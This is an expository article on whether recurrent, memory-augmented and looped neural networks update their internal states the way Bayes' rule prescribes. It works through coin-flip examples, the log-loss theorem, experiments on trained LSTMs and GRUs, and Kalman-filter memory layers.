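# Whether neural networks with internal reasoning steps can be modelled as Bayesian updating

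## Networks with and without internal steps, and Bayes' rule

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Bayesian updating is probability theory's rule for revising beliefs. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis and, after each observation, shifts probability toward the hypotheses that made the observation more likely. Many networks now work through a series of steps before answering, and each step changes a stored record that the next step depends on. Researchers disagree about whether Bayesian updating is a good model of these changes. They disagree both about what the networks do and about what should count as an update.

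For a feedforward network the question has only a thin version. Such a network passes its input once through a fixed number of layers and keeps nothing afterwards, so it is a plain function, y = f(x). One can compare y with the answer that Bayes' rule gives for x, and that is about all, since there is no earlier belief from which the network could have moved. A network with memory has a stored state h. Each step computes a new state from the old one and the current input:

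hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

We now have a sequence of states, h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and can ask whether it changes the way a sequence of Bayesian beliefs would. The equation is very general. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) also apply it to the human mind, which they treat as a process whose state evolves in response to outside stimuli.

### Where a network keeps its state

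In a recurrent network, the oldest of the designs with memory, the state is stored in the activity of the units, so an input can affect the network's behaviour much later. The simplest example in *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) is the "perfect integrator", x(t+1) = x(t) + i(t), which keeps a running total of its inputs that doesn't shrink or grow on its own. The LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, adds a gate that uses the context to control how much of each input is added to the total.

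In 2014 two groups moved the memory outside the units. *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014) divides the work among four components: one converts the input into an internal form, one writes it to memory and may revise older entries, one searches the memory, and one words the answer. Suppose the input is a story in which Joe picks up the milk, travels to the office, leaves the milk and goes to the bathroom. To answer "Where is the milk now?", the network first retrieves the sentence "Joe left the milk". It then searches again, using both the question and that sentence as its query, finds that Joe travelled to the office, and answers "office". This process changes the memory but not the weights. One can also give a Bayesian account of training, which does change the weights, but that is a different subject.

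The Neural Turing Machine (Graves et al.) pairs a network, the controller, with a matrix of memory rows M(i). To read, the controller produces weights w(i) that sum to one and takes the average r = Σ w(i)M(i). To write, it partly erases each row and then adds new content, again in proportion to a set of weights. A conventional computer would select one row, but the Neural Turing Machine spreads each read and write across the rows so that every operation is differentiable and gradient descent, the standard training method, can adjust the whole machine.

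Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, applied the same softening to question answering. Their network turns the question into a vector u and each stored sentence into a vector mᵢ, scores each sentence by the product u·mᵢ, and converts the scores into positive weights pᵢ that sum to one. It forms a weighted average o of the sentences' output vectors and adds it to the query:

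uₖ₊₁ = uₖ + oₖ

The network makes several such lookups, called "hops", before it answers. On questions whose answer depends on two sentences of the story, the error rate was 62.0% with one hop, 15.6% with two and 14.0% with three. On questions that depend on three sentences, the rates were 76.9%, 31.6% and 33.1%, so the third hop didn't help there. The weights pᵢ form a distribution over stored sentences, not over the places where the milk might be, so they aren't yet beliefs about where the milk is.

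The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, keeps its whole context instead of a compressed state, and retrieves information from it by attention, a weighted lookup much like a hop. Within a single pass, as Mozer and colleagues stress, it is a feedforward network, in which activity flows only from shallow layers to deep ones. It becomes a network with memory when it generates text, because each token (a word or part of a word) it produces joins the context and becomes input to the next pass. Chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, deliberately uses this route. Once a result from the deepest layer is written down, it is available to the shallowest layer at the next token.

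If a model has not written down a choice, it may not have made one. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It replied "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, and no number fits all three. Gemini 3 Thinking chose 42 in its reasoning text but then replied "lower" to a guess of 42, so having a record in the context does not guarantee that the model will use it. Other models may have been trained to avoid this particular failure.

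The last device, the looped transformer, does its extra computation in the depth of the network and adds no text. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) defines it as a transformer that replaces a stack of distinct layers with repeated applications of one shared block. Huginn-3.5B is a language model of this type. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), its results on reasoning benchmarks improve with up to 50 loops, each of which requires a full pass through the shared block. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes smaller looped models that solve puzzles. One, the Tiny Reasoning Model, is a single small network that repeatedly refines a hidden reasoning state together with its current answer. Others stop when the state settles at a fixed point.

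### Unrolling, and what it leaves over

The contrast between the two kinds of network is less sharp than it looks. Take a recurrent network and run it for exactly three steps:

h₃ = f(f(f(h₀, x₁), x₂), x₃)

Read from the inside out, this is a feedforward network three blocks deep, in which every block has the same weights and receives its own piece of the input. This construction, called unrolling, works for any fixed number of steps. In *Going in circles is the way forward*, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) point out that a feedforward network is also a recurrent network whose recurrent connections all have weight zero, so they regard feedforward networks as the special case.

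Sharing weights across the blocks restricts the network, though apparently only mildly for reasoning. *RecurTrace* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Saunshi and others that a block of k layers looped L times can rival an ordinary network of kL layers. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) adds, from the same work, that the looped network nearly matches the deeper one on reasoning but falls short on memorization. We would expect this if reasoning requires depth and memorization requires separate weights.

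If some recurrent networks with a fixed number of steps perform Bayesian updates, then so do some feedforward networks, because unrolling such a recurrent network gives a feedforward one that computes the same function by the same operations. Each update from one step to the next becomes an update from one block to the next.

Two differences remain. The first is that a feedforward network uses the same number of layers for every input, while a recurrent one can run until some condition is met. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent image classifier by Spoerer and colleagues that stops when the entropy of its output probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, falls below a threshold. It finishes quickly on many images and takes more steps on hard ones. By adjusting the threshold, its designers roughly matched the accuracy of several separate feedforward networks with the same average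 amount of computation.

Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2020) argue in *MEMO* that a standard network's computation grows with the size of its input, regardless of the problem's difficulty. Their network instead makes a variable number of hops over its memory. A second, small network learns by reinforcement when to stop. It compares the attention weights of successive hops, because attention that stays on the same slot suggests there is nothing more to fetch. The reward favours correct answers and fewer hops.

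The other remaining difference is that the recurrent network carries a state forward. After three inputs it holds h₃ and can take a fourth input immediately. Its three-block counterpart has no place for a fourth input, so it needs another block and usually has to process the first three inputs again. Fixed depth also limits which computations a network can carry out over long sequences. Carrying a state forward resembles Bayesian updating, since a Bayesian who has processed three observations keeps the resulting probabilities and need not look at the observations again.

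### Evidence steps and internal steps

The equation hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) takes an input at every step, but many of the networks above often update their state without new input. An evidence step changes the state using new input from outside, such as the next sentence of the story, the user's next message, or a page that a search tool returns. An internal step changes the state without new input, h′ = g(h). Examples include a second hop over a finished story, the tenth pass through a looped block, and a token of reasoning that the model wrote itself.

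Whether a step counts as internal depends on what is included in the network's state. In the milk story, if the state is only the query vector u, the second hop looks like the arrival of evidence, because it adds something u did not contain before, namely that Joe travelled to the office. If the state also includes the memory, the hop only moves information that was already there. The second definition is the one to use when asking what the network as a whole has learned about the world, since under the first, a person who rereads her own notes would be gathering evidence each time. The first is still defensible, and much discussion of attention "conditioning" on context tacitly adopts it.

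Language models usually choose the tokens they write partly at random, and the random draw comes from outside the network's state. But the draw carries no information about the subject under discussion, so writing a token still counts as an internal step. A calculator's reply is harder to classify. It comes from outside, which makes it an evidence step by definition, but its content follows entirely from numbers the network already had.

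Mozer and colleagues classify recurrent transformers by the number of input tokens per recurrence step. This classification is close to the distinction between evidence and internal steps, but it concerns what a designer can parallelize in training rather than where information comes from, so the two don't always match. A model with a ratio below one must have internal steps. "Latent thought" models are an example, since they feed their own hidden vectors back several times before they read the next token. Looped transformers have a ratio above one because all the tokens go through the loop together, but each pass after the first is still an internal step.

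### Bayes' rule on a coin

For a hypothesis H and an observation x, Bayes' rule reads

P(H | x) = P(x | H) · P(H) / P(x)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before observing x. P(x | H) is the likelihood, the probability of x if H is true. The result, P(H | x), is the posterior, the probability of H after observing x.

Suppose a coin is either fair or biased, with a prior probability of 0.5 for each, and a biased coin lands heads 80% of the time. The chance of heads on the first flip is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the chance of tails is 0.35. The probability that the coin is biased rises to 0.4/0.65 ≈ 0.615 after heads and falls to 0.1/0.35 ≈ 0.286 after tails.

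A network that predicts text or coin flips normally outputs something closer to the posterior predictive than to the posterior. The posterior predictive is the probability of the next observation, averaged over the hypotheses using their posterior weights. After one head, the predictive probability of heads is 0.615 × 0.8 + 0.385 × 0.5 = 0.685, and after one tail it is 0.586. A network could get these probabilities right without containing anything that corresponds to "the coin is biased".

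Repeated updating is simplest in odds, the probability of bias divided by the probability of fairness. Each head multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each tail by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Heads, heads, tails gives 1.6 × 1.6 × 0.4 = 1.024, which is a probability of 0.506. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log odds follow the perfect integrator, x(t+1) = x(t) + i(t), with i equal to 0.470 for a head and −0.916 for a tail. One recurrent unit could perform this update flip by flip, and a feedforward network that receives all three flips together could add the same three numbers in a single layer.

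Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, make the general point that one can reach the same posterior by updating sequentially, with the belief after each round as the prior for the next, or by updating on all the evidence at once. A correct final answer therefore doesn't show which method a network used.

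Bayesian updating also requires the expected next belief to equal the present belief, which is called the martingale property. Before the flip, the posterior has a 0.65 chance of being 0.615 and a 0.35 chance of being 0.286. Its expected value is therefore 0.65 × 0.615 + 0.35 × 0.286 = 0.5, which equals the prior.

E[P(H | x)] = Σₓ P(x) · P(H | x) = Σₓ P(H and x)

= P(H), because exactly one of the possible observations x will occur.

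Anyone who can foresee that evidence will raise her confidence should have raised it already. The property concerns only the direction of the change, which the believer can't predict, and not its size. The average must use the believer's own probabilities, 0.65 for heads and 0.35 for tails, which is easy to overlook in an experiment. An experimenter who knows that the coin is biased expects heads with probability 0.8, and so expects the believer's probability of bias to rise to about 0.55, even though the believer has made no mistake. The test is therefore valid only if the experimenter draws fair and biased coins in the proportions that the prior assumes. Passing it is only weak evidence of Bayesian updating by itself, since a network that never changed its probabilities would also pass.

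So far the coin has stayed the same coin. Filtering is repeated Bayesian updating about a hidden state that may itself change between observations. Let someone swap the coin for the other kind with probability 0.1 after every flip. After a first head the probability of bias is 0.615, and allowing for the swap it becomes 0.615 × 0.9 + 0.385 × 0.1 = 0.592. A second head lifts it to 0.699, against 0.719 had there been no swapping. In general, with b(s) for the probability of hidden state s,

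bₜ(s) ∝ P(xₜ | s) · Σₛ′ P(s | s′) · bₜ₋₁(s′)

where ∝ means that one rescales the results to sum to one. The full set of these probabilities is the belief state. Mozer and colleagues also allow a belief state to be a plain set of facts, but Bayes' rule needs the probabilities. The new belief state depends on the old one and the current observation, which is the form of the recurrent equation, and this likeness is what first makes a Bayesian reading of recurrent networks attractive. It is thin evidence, though. A bank balance has the same form.

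A Bayesian filter has internal steps in a sense, since its probability moved from 0.615 to 0.592 without a new flip. But these are probabilities of different propositions. The first is the probability that the coin used for the last flip was biased, which is still 0.615, and the second is the probability that the coin used for the next flip will be biased. The martingale property holds for a fixed proposition, and for a fixed proposition Bayes' rule leaves the posterior equal to the prior when there is no new observation.

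An internal step is useful only if it changes something. For example, a looped network might receive heads, heads, tails, and put the probability that the coin is biased at 0.6 after one loop and at 0.506, the correct value, after five. If this change is treated as an update about the coin, it violates Bayes' rule, because the network saw no new flips between the two loops. The change can also be described as computing a posterior that the three flips had already fixed, or as an update about the result of arithmetic the network was uncertain about. The dispute over internal steps is largely about which of these descriptions to prefer.

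### Four strengths of the claim

The claim that a network "is Bayesian" can also be stronger or weaker. Tsvilodub and colleagues listed four requirements, from easiest to hardest to meet, and tested them on language models that recommend flights. We can explain these requirements with the coin example.

The weakest claim is that the network behaves as a Bayesian would. Suppose its task is to call the coin fair or biased, whichever is more probable. A network that answers "biased" whenever the share of heads exceeds a fixed cutoff, about 66.1%, will agree with Bayes' rule after any number of flips, even if nothing inside it represents the probability of bias. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that many different beliefs lead to the same choice. The weakest claim may be enough for someone who only wants to predict the network's answers on familiar kinds of input.

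A stronger claim is that the network represents the beliefs. The usual evidence comes from a probe, a simple model that researchers train to read a quantity off the network's internal activity. But a linear probe would also recover the log odds of bias perfectly from a network that only counts heads and tails, because the log odds are 0.470 times the number of heads minus 0.916 times the number of tails. Whether such a network contains the posterior, or only the counts needed to compute it, depends partly on how much computation the probe is allowed to do.

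The network might also use the beliefs it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between information that researchers can decode and information that later computation depends on. In human vision, for example, researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorize. To test for dependence, the paper recommends removing or altering the information and observing the effect on later computation. If the coin network uses its belief that the coin is biased, overwriting that belief with 0.9 should change its forecast of heads to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. If the forecast doesn't change, the network computed it another way.

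The most demanding claim is that the network computes with its beliefs as Bayesian theory prescribes. Tsvilodub and colleagues apply this to the step from a belief to a choice, where the theory prescribes weighing each option by its expected utility. A theory of updating has to apply it to an earlier step, from the old belief and a new observation to the new belief. A network could store a table of correct posteriors for every count of heads and tails up to ten flips, and read its forecasts off that table. It would behave well, represent the right beliefs and use them, without ever multiplying a prior by a likelihood. Changing the prior would reveal this. If the new prior is that only one coin in ten is biased, a network that does the multiplication puts the probability of a biased coin at 0.151 after a single head, while the table still gives 0.615.

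## The view that training makes a network with memory update by Bayes' rule

Engineers usually train a network with memory to predict what comes next, without including Bayes' rule in the training procedure. This view holds that the network learns to update by Bayes' rule anyway, because no other way of using past observations predicts as well on average. The case for it is based on a short theorem about the loss that training minimizes, and on experiments with small networks whose behaviour and memory researchers could compare with an exact Bayesian calculation.

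### The log-loss theorem

For each training sequence, the trainer draws a hidden task θ from a prior P(θ) over a family of tasks, then draws observations from that task. For example, the task might be to predict flips of either a fair coin or a biased one, with each coin chosen with probability 0.5. The network receives the observations but never θ. Before each observation, it outputs a distribution q over what might come next. If x comes next, the network's log loss is −log q(x), which is small if q gave x a high probability and very large if q gave x a probability near zero.

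Now fix one particular past and consider every training sequence that begins with it. Among those sequences the next observation has the distribution

p(x | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) · P(x | θ, past)

which is the posterior predictive. Bayes' rule comes in here, through the sampling. Of the sequences that begin with a head, 61.5% come from a biased coin, simply because biased coins land heads more often. Writing p(x) for p(x | past), the expected loss of a forecast q after this past is

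−Σₓ p(x) log q(x) = −Σₓ p(x) log p(x) + Σₓ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The network can't affect the first term on the right, the entropy of p. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Since log z ≤ z − 1 for any positive z, with equality only at z = 1,

Σₓ p(x) log [q(x)/p(x)] ≤ Σₓ p(x) [q(x)/p(x) − 1] ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

The left side is the KL divergence with its sign reversed. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. The same argument holds for every past that can occur, so the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the one that always outputs the posterior predictive.

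*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the result for sequences, and describes the training samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule". *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) proves it for networks that receive a whole dataset at once. It also shows that the training loss equals the average KL divergence between the posterior predictive and the network's prediction, plus a constant. So of two imperfect predictors, the one with the lower loss is closer to the posterior predictive on average, even on problems where nobody can compute the exact posterior.

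The theorem identifies the forecast that minimizes expected loss, but not how strongly training pushes a network toward it. After one head, the posterior predictive probability of another is 0.685. A network that forecasts this has an expected loss of 0.6233 (using natural logarithms), while one that ignores the flip and keeps forecasting 0.65 has an expected loss of 0.6260. The Bayesian forecast therefore lowers the expected loss by less than half of one percent.

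Ortega and colleagues call the matching training procedure memory-based meta-learning. In each round, the trainer resets the network's memory to the same starting state, draws a task, has the network predict a sequence step by step, adds up the losses, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The network learns at two speeds. Its weights change slowly, over many thousands of tasks. After training, it adapts to a new task only by changing its memory, and according to the theorem, this faster learning should be Bayesian.

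### What the memory has to hold

A recurrent network's forecasts depend on earlier observations only through its current state. If two different pasts lead to the same state, the network must make the same forecast after both, and must keep doing so for as long as the later observations match. If the posterior predictive differs between the two cases at any point, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, and the network's loss is not the lowest possible. A network with the lowest possible loss must therefore be in different states after any two pasts that call for different forecasts, now or later. Its state is then a sufficient statistic, which is a summary of the data that loses nothing relevant to the forecasts.

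Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely at the start. After n flips, h of them heads, the posterior predictive probability of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so the numbers of heads and tails are a sufficient statistic. The current forecast is not a sufficient statistic, because it is 0.5 both after one head and one tail and after five of each, but one more head should raise it to 3/5 = 0.6 in the first case and only to 7/13 ≈ 0.538 in the second. A network that stored only its forecast could not get both right, so its memory must also reflect how much evidence the forecast is based on.

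A network that predicts the next observation optimally at every step already has in its state everything it needs to predict the whole future, even though its loss scores only the next observation. Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019) explain in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* that this holds in general because the probability of any future sequence is a product of next-step probabilities.

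For the coin, the theory predicts memory states arranged in a triangular lattice, with one point for each combination of heads and tails counts, so heads then tails should lead to the same point as tails then heads. Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells on 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each ten flips long, and plotted its memory states along their two main directions of variation. The plot closely resembled the lattice.

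However, this requirement is looser than storing the posterior. Ortega and colleagues point out that nothing in the loss favours the smallest sufficient summary, so a network may also keep the order of the flips, which is irrelevant to the bias. A transformer that keeps its whole context meets the requirement trivially. Gregor and colleagues saw the same difficulty with memories that store every past input, and suggested that a belief state should be compact and easy to access. The network can also discard evidence that has no bearing on future observations. For example, if a coin is biased on its first flip only, that flip is evidence about which coin it is, but an optimal predictor can forget it because it doesn't help predict later flips.

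### Trained networks compared with exact Bayesian ones

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether gradient descent gets near the optimum on 14 tasks simple enough to have known Bayes-optimal solutions. In ten of the tasks, an LSTM network predicted symbols or numbers drawn from a distribution with an unknown parameter. In the other four, the network chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, and was trained to maximise its winnings rather than to make accurate predictions. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The researchers trained ten networks on each task, with 32 units per layer for prediction and 256 for the slot machines.

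The trained networks' behaviour was "virtually indistinguishable" from that of the Bayes-optimal agents. Networks from different training runs behaved differently at first, then converged on the same near-optimal behaviour. In the researchers' plots, the match also held in episodes of 30 steps, longer than any in training.

Mikulik and colleagues then compared the internal states using simulation, a concept from theoretical computer science. One machine simulates another if a fixed translation maps the other's states to its own so that every transition and output still matches. The researchers fed the same observations to an LSTM and a Bayes-optimal agent, and trained a small network to translate the states of one into the states of the other. Translation from the LSTM to the Bayesian agent worked almost without error, but in the other direction the translated states sometimes produced clearly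 wrong outputs. The researchers attribute this to the LSTM distinguishing pasts that a Bayesian agent need not distinguish. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the Bayesian agent the same counts but may leave the LSTM in two different states, and a fixed translation cannot map the Bayesian agent's single state to both.

The successful translation from LSTM states to Bayesian states is limited evidence of Bayesian updating, because the translating network had three hidden layers and could do some of the calculation itself. An LSTM that kept only a jumbled record of its inputs might therefore translate well into counts. This fits the slot machine results, where the states of untrained LSTMs often matched the Bayesian states about as well as those of trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random recurrent network puts almost every history in a different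 memory state, and so records everything. Before translating, they reduced the LSTM's state to as many dimensions as the sufficient statistic has, between two and four. These dimensions captured 88% to 97% of the variation in trained networks, but 93% to 98% in untrained ones, so the high figures for trained networks are also weak evidence. The better evidence is that the trained LSTMs' outputs agreed with the Bayesian agent's, and that the overall structure of the untrained networks did not resemble the Bayesian agent's.

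Foucault and Meyniel (2021), in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, ran a more direct test on a harder problem. Their networks predicted a sequence of zeros and ones in which the probability of a one jumped, at random and unannounced moments, to a new value anywhere between 0 and 1. In this filtering problem, a good predictor should average over many observations while the probability is stable and quickly discount the old ones after a jump. The networks used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, and had only 11 units each. Their predictions scored 99% on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is the exact Bayesian solution.

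A delta rule, which moves the forecast a fixed fraction of the way toward each new observation, ended up ten times as far from the optimum as the GRU. The researchers also removed one mechanism of the GRU at a time and retrained the network. It was six times as far from the optimum without gating, which lets one unit's activity multiply another's, four times as far without connections between different units, and twelve times as far with fixed random recurrent weights. Even with 1,000 units, a network without gating reached only 97.6% of optimal performance, and the researchers estimated that it would need more than 10,000 units to match the GRU with 11.

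An optimal filter makes larger updates when its estimate is less certain. After a surprising run of observations, it assigns a higher probability to a jump, becomes less certain of its estimate, and gives the next observation more weight. Foucault and Meyniel trained the networks only to predict, yet a linear readout of the 11 units' activity had a median correlation of 0.82 with the precision of the exact posterior, a measure of how narrow the posterior is. The next update tended to be larger when this readout was lower, with a correlation of −0.79, compared with −0.88 in the optimal solution.

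A correlation like this could arise even if the network did not use its precision for anything. The researchers therefore altered the units' activity to change the precision readout without changing the current forecast. The size of the next update changed as the theory predicts, but not in networks that lacked any one of the three mechanisms. Of the experiments in this section, this one best supports the claim that a network uses a representation of uncertainty rather than just behaving as if it did.

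Their networks also learned structure that barely affected the loss. In a further experiment, each symbol's probability depended on the previous symbol, so there were two hidden probabilities. GRUs trained on these sequences scored 98% of optimal. Estimates of both probabilities could be read from their activity at once, with a correlation of 0.97 to the exact estimates, although only one probability was relevant to any single forecast. In some environments the two probabilities always jumped together. A Bayesian who sees signs of a jump in one should then begin to doubt her estimate of the other, even without new observations that bear directly on it. GRUs trained in these environments showed this effect significantly more than GRUs trained where the jumps were independent, although the coupling made very little difference to prediction scores. The small reward for Bayesian forecasts in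 the coin example is therefore not always an obstacle in practice.

### From coins to datasets and text

All of these networks were recurrent, but the theorem applies to any architecture. Müller and colleagues trained a transformer on artificial datasets drawn from a prior of their choice. Given a dataset and a new input x, it had to predict the matching output y. In one test the prior was a Gaussian process, a distribution over smooth functions for which the exact posterior predictive is known. The transformer's means and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones. They remained very close with datasets of up to 2,000 examples, and training on more artificial datasets brought them closer. When the researchers made the smoothness and scale of the functions uncertain, no exact solution was available for comparison. The transformer had a lower loss than two standard approximations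 and ran more than 200 times as fast as the quicker of them.

This is excellent evidence that a network can learn to output the posterior predictive, but much weaker evidence about updating, because the transformer received all the examples together and answered in a single pass. It never had a belief after three examples that it revised after the fourth. Ortega and colleagues make the same distinction when they remark that training with memory, unlike training without it, also produces an update rule.

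Language models raise a further difficulty because nobody sorts their training text into tasks drawn from a prior. Ortega and colleagues argued that tasks can arise unplanned. If a network with finitely many memory states reads an endless stream from a single finite source, it must return to some state repeatedly. The stretches between these returns are then like separate training sequences that all start from the same memory, and the source's state at the start of each stretch serves as the hidden task. They noted the drawback that nobody then controls what the network learns to infer.

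In 2021, Xie and colleagues applied this view to language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In-context learning is a change in a trained model's predictions caused by examples in its input, with its weights unchanged. They proposed that each training document has a hidden concept, such as its subject and style, which a model must infer from the early part of the document to predict the rest. When a user later gives the model several worked examples of one task, it treats them as evidence about the concept they share. A string of unrelated examples doesn't look like an ordinary document, so the theorem alone doesn't cover this case. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still succeed under certain conditions, for artificial text drawn from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are sources whose hidden state changes from one word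 to the next. They also trained transformers and LSTMs on a small artificial dataset of this kind, and both showed in-context learning. The proof doesn't establish whether real text resembles such a mixture closely enough for the result to apply.

### Memory updates derived from Bayes' rule

One can also work in the other direction, starting from Bayes' rule and deriving a memory update for a network to use. The simplest case is the Kalman filter, the exact Bayesian update when the hidden quantity and the noise both have normal distributions. Let the hidden quantity have prior mean m and variance P, and let each observation x equal that quantity plus noise of variance R. Then

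K = P/(P + R), m ← m + K(x − m), P ← (1 − K)P

The gain K determines how much of the prediction error x − m is added to the mean. It is large when the variance of the current estimate is large relative to the noise variance, and it shrinks as observations accumulate. The table uses a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, with observations 4 and then 1. Its last column shows a delta rule with a fixed learning rate of 0.5.

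| Observation | Gain K | Bayesian mean | Bayesian variance | Mean with fixed rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1/3 | 1.5 |

The two rules agree after one observation. At the second, the Bayesian filter's uncertainty has fallen, so its estimate moves only a third of the way toward 1, while the fixed rule's estimate again moves half of the way. If the observations arrive in the opposite order, the Bayesian mean still ends at 1.67, because the order of the evidence doesn't matter when the hidden quantity is constant. The fixed rule ends at 2.25. It stores an estimate but no uncertainty, so it moves the same fraction of the way toward its hundredth observation as toward its first.

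The fixed rule is the exact Bayesian filter if the hidden quantity drifts between observations by a random amount with variance 0.5. The first observation reduces the posterior variance to 0.5, the drift raises it back to 1, and the gain is therefore 1/2 again, as it is at every later step. Whether an update follows Bayes' rule thus depends on which hypotheses and prior are assumed. This matters for trained networks because nobody wrote down their hypotheses.

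Dowling, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Memory by Design*, build the Kalman update into a network layer, which they call the Bayesian Layer. Its memory is a matrix that associates keys with values, as in many recent recurrent designs. The layer stores a mean M, its best estimate of that matrix, and a covariance P, which records its uncertainty about each direction in the space of keys and about how the directions are related. When a key k arrives with a value v and noise variance r², the layer (after allowing for any drift) computes

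u = P k, β = 1/(r² + k·u)

M ← M + β u (v − v̂)ᵀ, P ← P − β u uᵀ

where v̂ is the value that the old memory predicts for k. With a single dimension, k = 1, r² = 1 and no drift, these equations reproduce the Bayesian columns of the table. If one instead resets P to the same multiple of the identity matrix before every write, the result is a delta rule. Dowling and colleagues show that several existing layers, including DeltaNet and the Kimi Linear model's memory layer, are of this form.

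The covariance protects old memories. In one worked example, two keys, A and B, overlap by about 0.77, and the layer has already stored the value for B several times. With a delta rule, the next write at A would change the recalled value at B by 0.77 times as much as the recalled value at A. In the Bayesian Layer the ratio is about 0.25, because the variance in the direction of B is already fairly low and the layer writes mostly along the part of A that B does not share. In recall tests, the layer did better on sequences longer than those it was trained on, and with greater overlap between keys.

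Garner and Tong (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Recurrence in Neural Networks*, had earlier derived a recurrent unit from Bayes' rule by a different route. They began with the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that many networks apply to a weighted sum of their inputs. If an observation comes from one of two normal distributions that differ only in their means, the posterior probability that it came from the first is exactly a sigmoid of a weighted sum plus a constant, and the constant includes the log odds of the prior. Over a sequence, the posterior at each step becomes the prior for the next, so the log odds of the unit's previous output are fed back in place of the fixed prior log odds. The unit therefore keeps a running total of log odds, as in the coin example.

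Such a unit assumes that the feature it detects is present or absent throughout the whole sequence. To relax this, Garner and Tong added a probability z that the earlier context is still relevant. If it is, the previous output h carries over, and if not, the unit falls back on a base rate p. The prior for the next step is therefore

(1 − z) p + z h

This works like the forget gate of an LSTM. It also gives exactly the same result as filtering for the swapped coin. A swap with probability 0.1 has the same effect as forgetting with probability 0.2 and starting again from 0.5, so the result is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.615 = 0.592.

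The exact unit was unstable in training, because log odds go to infinity as a probability approaches 0 or 1. Garner and Tong therefore replaced the log odds with a straight-line approximation and let each unit's prior depend on a weighted sum of all the units' previous outputs. The result was very close to part of a GRU. This is some reason to think that gates suit filtering, and it agrees with Foucault and Meyniel's finding that a network without gates does much worse. The similarity doesn't show that the gates of a trained GRU contain probabilities, because training can set the same weights to values with no such meaning.

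The Bayesian Layer result is limited in a similar way. The layer applies Bayes' rule exactly, but only to the contents of a memory matrix, under a probabilistic model that Dowling and colleagues chose. Other parts of the network produce the keys, values and noise variances, and training adjusts those parts to predict text. Dowling and colleagues state that their model assigns no probabilities to the raw input. A language model built from such layers would apply Bayes' rule thousands of times per sentence, but the probabilities it gives for a medical diagnosis might still change in ways that violate the rule.

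### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes the best possible predictor on the training distribution, and a real network may not be that predictor. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the minimum, and say this depends on the architecture, the optimizer, the memory capacity and the difficulty of the tasks. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) stresses that the theorem doesn't show that any given architecture can represent or learn the optimal function, and reports large differences between architectures in controlled comparisons.

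Gregor and colleagues describe a case in which training on next-step prediction is sufficient in theory but fails in practice. They trained networks on first-person views of movement through a simulated three-dimensional city. To predict these views optimally, a network would need a map of the city in its memory. But the next image is almost always predictable from the last few, so errors in the map have almost no effect on the loss, and training does little to correct them. When the researchers trained the networks to predict further ahead, they could recover the city's layout from the networks' memory much more accurately.

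A network whose loss is very near the minimum can still make large errors, because the excess loss is an average over pasts. Suppose that after one past in 10,000 the correct forecast is 0.99 and the network's forecast is 0.5. This error adds only about 0.00006 to the average loss. A network could therefore be badly non-Bayesian about rare evidence and still have a nearly optimal loss, and rare evidence is often what people most want a system to handle well.

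The theorem doesn't cover data unlike the training data. A past that never occurs in training contributes nothing to the loss, so a network can reach the minimum whatever it forecasts after that past. Ortega and colleagues make this point about sequences longer than those in training. Mikulik and colleagues' networks succeeded at 30 steps because of how they generalize, which the theorem didn't guarantee. Foucault and Meyniel's results were mixed. GRUs trained on sequences where each symbol depended on the previous one still did well on sequences without that dependence, but those trained on the simpler sequences did much worse on the more structured ones.

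A network that forecasts poorly on new data may still be updating by Bayes' rule. For example, a network might be trained on equal numbers of fair and biased coins, then used where only one coin in ten is biased. After a head, a perfect Bayesian with the training prior still forecasts 0.685, while the correct forecast for the new coins is 0.545. The network is wrong about the new coins because its prior is out of date, but its updating may be faultless. A poor score on new data can't distinguish this from a network that has stopped following any rule. Distinguishing them requires checking whether the network's successive forecasts are consistent with a single prior. The range of tasks in training may also affect what the network learned in the first place.

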